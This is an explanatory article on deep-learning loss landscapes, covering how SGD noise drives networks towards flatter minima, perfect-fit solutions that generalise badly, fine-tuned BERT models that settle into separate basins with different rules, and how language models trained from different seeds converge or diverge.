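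The networks drifted back towards an end of the path, even through one stretch where the loss rose. They drifted faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes the drift. The comparison between learning rates accounted for the larger steps by measuring time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Momentum and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, strengthened the effect.

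This is good evidence that noise pushes networks along the path towards lower curvature. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because SGD left the path when it wasn't regularly corrected. Di Carlo and colleagues also point out that their method finds only some of the many low-loss paths, and curvature may rise less along others.

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both loss and curvature on the straight line between the finished copies. The loss barrier shrank quickly as the copies shared more training, but the rise in curvature lasted longer. A larger ResNet on CIFAR-100 gave similar results. This suggests that noise can still separate networks after the loss barrier between them has almost gone. They did not align the networks' units, so in both experiments the noise may have been holding networks near similar solutions with their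 units in a different order.

### Perfect fits that generalise badly

Some solutions fit the training data perfectly but do poorly on new examples. To find them, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, 2019) first trained image classifiers on random labels. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out random pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. After the classifiers had learned these labels, the researchers trained them on the original images with the correct labels.

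The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in percent. Every method reached at least 99.99% training accuracy from both starting points.

| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

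Data augmentation trains on shifted and mirrored versions of the images. Liu and colleagues did not align the networks, but they didn't need to, because networks with test accuracies of 84.8% and 56.0% cannot be copies of each other. The two networks may have had slightly different cross-entropy losses, but both classified every training image correctly.

Plain SGD seems to make only the changes needed to fit the correct labels. It moved the network by 0.21 times the size of the final weights from the random-label start, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) points out that once a network fits every example exactly, both the gradient and the noise from choosing batches vanish, so SGD stops moving. This noise can therefore push a network towards lower curvature only while some error remains.

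That paper also started SGD from a network with perfect training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Adding random noise to the labels during training kept SGD changing the weights. SGD then reached flatter solutions, with test accuracy within 1% of what it usually achieves from a random start. When it started from a solution found by full-batch gradient descent, with 76% test accuracy, it reached its usual test accuracy.

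Liu and colleagues argue that weight penalties and data augmentation help by changing the loss landscape far from the good solutions. This is plausible, because both change the loss that training minimises. A network that fits the original images perfectly may do badly on the shifted copies that augmentation adds. The networks that generalised badly also had larger weights, so a weight penalty raises their loss more. In these cases, the good and bad solutions no longer have equal loss.

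But momentum, which doesn't change the loss function, nearly closed the gap on its own. With the momentum setting used here, a steady gradient produces steps ten times as large as in plain SGD. Larger steps amplify the noise and make sharp minima unstable, which could be why the network left the bad region, but the paper didn't test this.

These bad solutions matter less in practice than you might expect from the 56.0%, because even plain SGD varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between runs from random starts. The experiment shows that training loss alone doesn't rule out such solutions, but it doesn't show that normal training is likely to find them.

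### Fine-tuned models that follow different rules

Models can reach similar scores on ordinary test data by using different rules. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse thanked the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor thanked the nurse", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear would predict that it does. Such a model can still do well on a standard test set, where sentences with the same words often have the same meaning.

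*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored similarly on MNLI, a standard data set for this task. But on pairs where the second sentence used only words from the first and did not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

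*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that these models fall into separate basins. All had started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer. The researchers measured the largest loss barrier on any segment of the straight line between each pair of models, then clustered the models by these values. Barriers were low within each of the two clusters and high between them.

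The models in the smaller cluster relied on matching words. Those in the larger one used sentence structure, but as a result many of them tended to treat any complete clause in the first sentence as true, even if the sentence says only that it might be. So neither basin is better for every input. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and a model's cluster predicted how well it handled questions whose words had been rearranged.

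Further training did not usually change which rule a model followed. In the task with pairs of questions, some models near the edge of the word-matching cluster moved towards the other cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are separate local minima that can trap training. Their measurements support separate basins, but the team didn't test whether the weights had reached minima.

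The alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues found no better order for the units than the original one. A better order may exist, but reordering cannot explain the different behaviour, because networks that differ only in the order of their units make the same mistakes. The two clusters did not have exactly equal losses, and their accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples also differed somewhat, so a careful enough test on ordinary data might have revealed part of the difference.

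Starting from a pretrained model usually makes the result less sensitive to small disturbances, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining ended with the highest barriers between disturbed copies. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable in some tests on mathematics problems.

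Other ways of fine-tuning can keep models closer together. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained the same language model with two methods, one based on random changes to the weights and the other on reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed smoothly along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights, with no significant drop. The test used only three points along the line and measured accuracy instead of loss, so it could have missed a small barrier.

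*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which limits the number of directions in which the weights can change. The loss barriers between the models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even when the models heavily overfitted their data. Neither paper tests whether its models follow the same rules on unusual inputs, so the low barriers don't contradict the results for BERT.

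### Do language models from different seeds become alike?

Two language models with the same loss can make quite different predictions. Suppose a text has two equally common kinds of context, each with two possible next words. Model A gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 in the first kind of context and 0.1 in the second, while model B does the opposite. Both have an average loss of 1.20, but they favor different next words in both kinds of context.

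Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this kind of disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models give the next word fragment s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the divergence is

Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all possible fragments. It is zero if the models agree completely, and 1.76 for models A and B. The comparison uses only the models' predictions, so it needs no alignment.

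Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds for each size of Pythia model that van der Wal and colleagues had compared. They compared the models' predictions at 4,662 positions in held-out text and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, the models give almost the same probability to every fragment, and their disagreement barely changes.
- Until about step 256, they learn how common each fragment is and quickly become more alike.
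- Until about step 2,000, they learn to use context and quickly grow apart.
- After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones end about as far apart as they began.

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models were getting better at predicting text while becoming less like one another. BERT models trained from different seeds also went through the last two phases, but the researchers had no versions saved early enough to check for the first two.

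Better prediction alone could explain part of the later convergence. A model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the model's average divergence from the true distribution of text, so two models with loss near that value must both be close to that distribution. If each model's loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value, Pinsker's inequality implies that their probabilities for any given next fragment differ by at most 0.2 on average. The models can still differ greatly in rare contexts, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs unlike the text on which we measure the loss.

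Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models differed most on rare words, where they ended further apart than they had started. The models agreed more on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Other measures of agreement give different results for the same training runs. Fehlauer and colleagues note that van der Wal and colleagues found the highest correlation between seeds early in training, around the second phase. Correlation can exaggerate agreement at that stage, because two models that predict only from how common each fragment is will rank the fragments alike, even if one model's predictions are much more confident. Still, the early peak means that the later convergence doesn't show up equally in every measure.

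Models trained from different seeds can also be similar internally. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 3 million weights from four seeds. They estimated how each attention head affects the prediction of different word fragments, then drew a map for each seed that placed fragments with similar patterns close together. The same kinds of fragments, such as numbers, spaces and the ends of words, appeared in the same parts of every map. The maps also developed similarly during training, with some differences.

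*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention models give to each fragment of a text. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Pythia models that differed only in their seed scored 0.82 on average. Models from different laboratories, with different training data, scored 0.76, and models before and after instruction tuning scored 0.97. The seed comparison used longer texts, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that changing the seed affects how attention is distributed across a text more than instruction tuning does.
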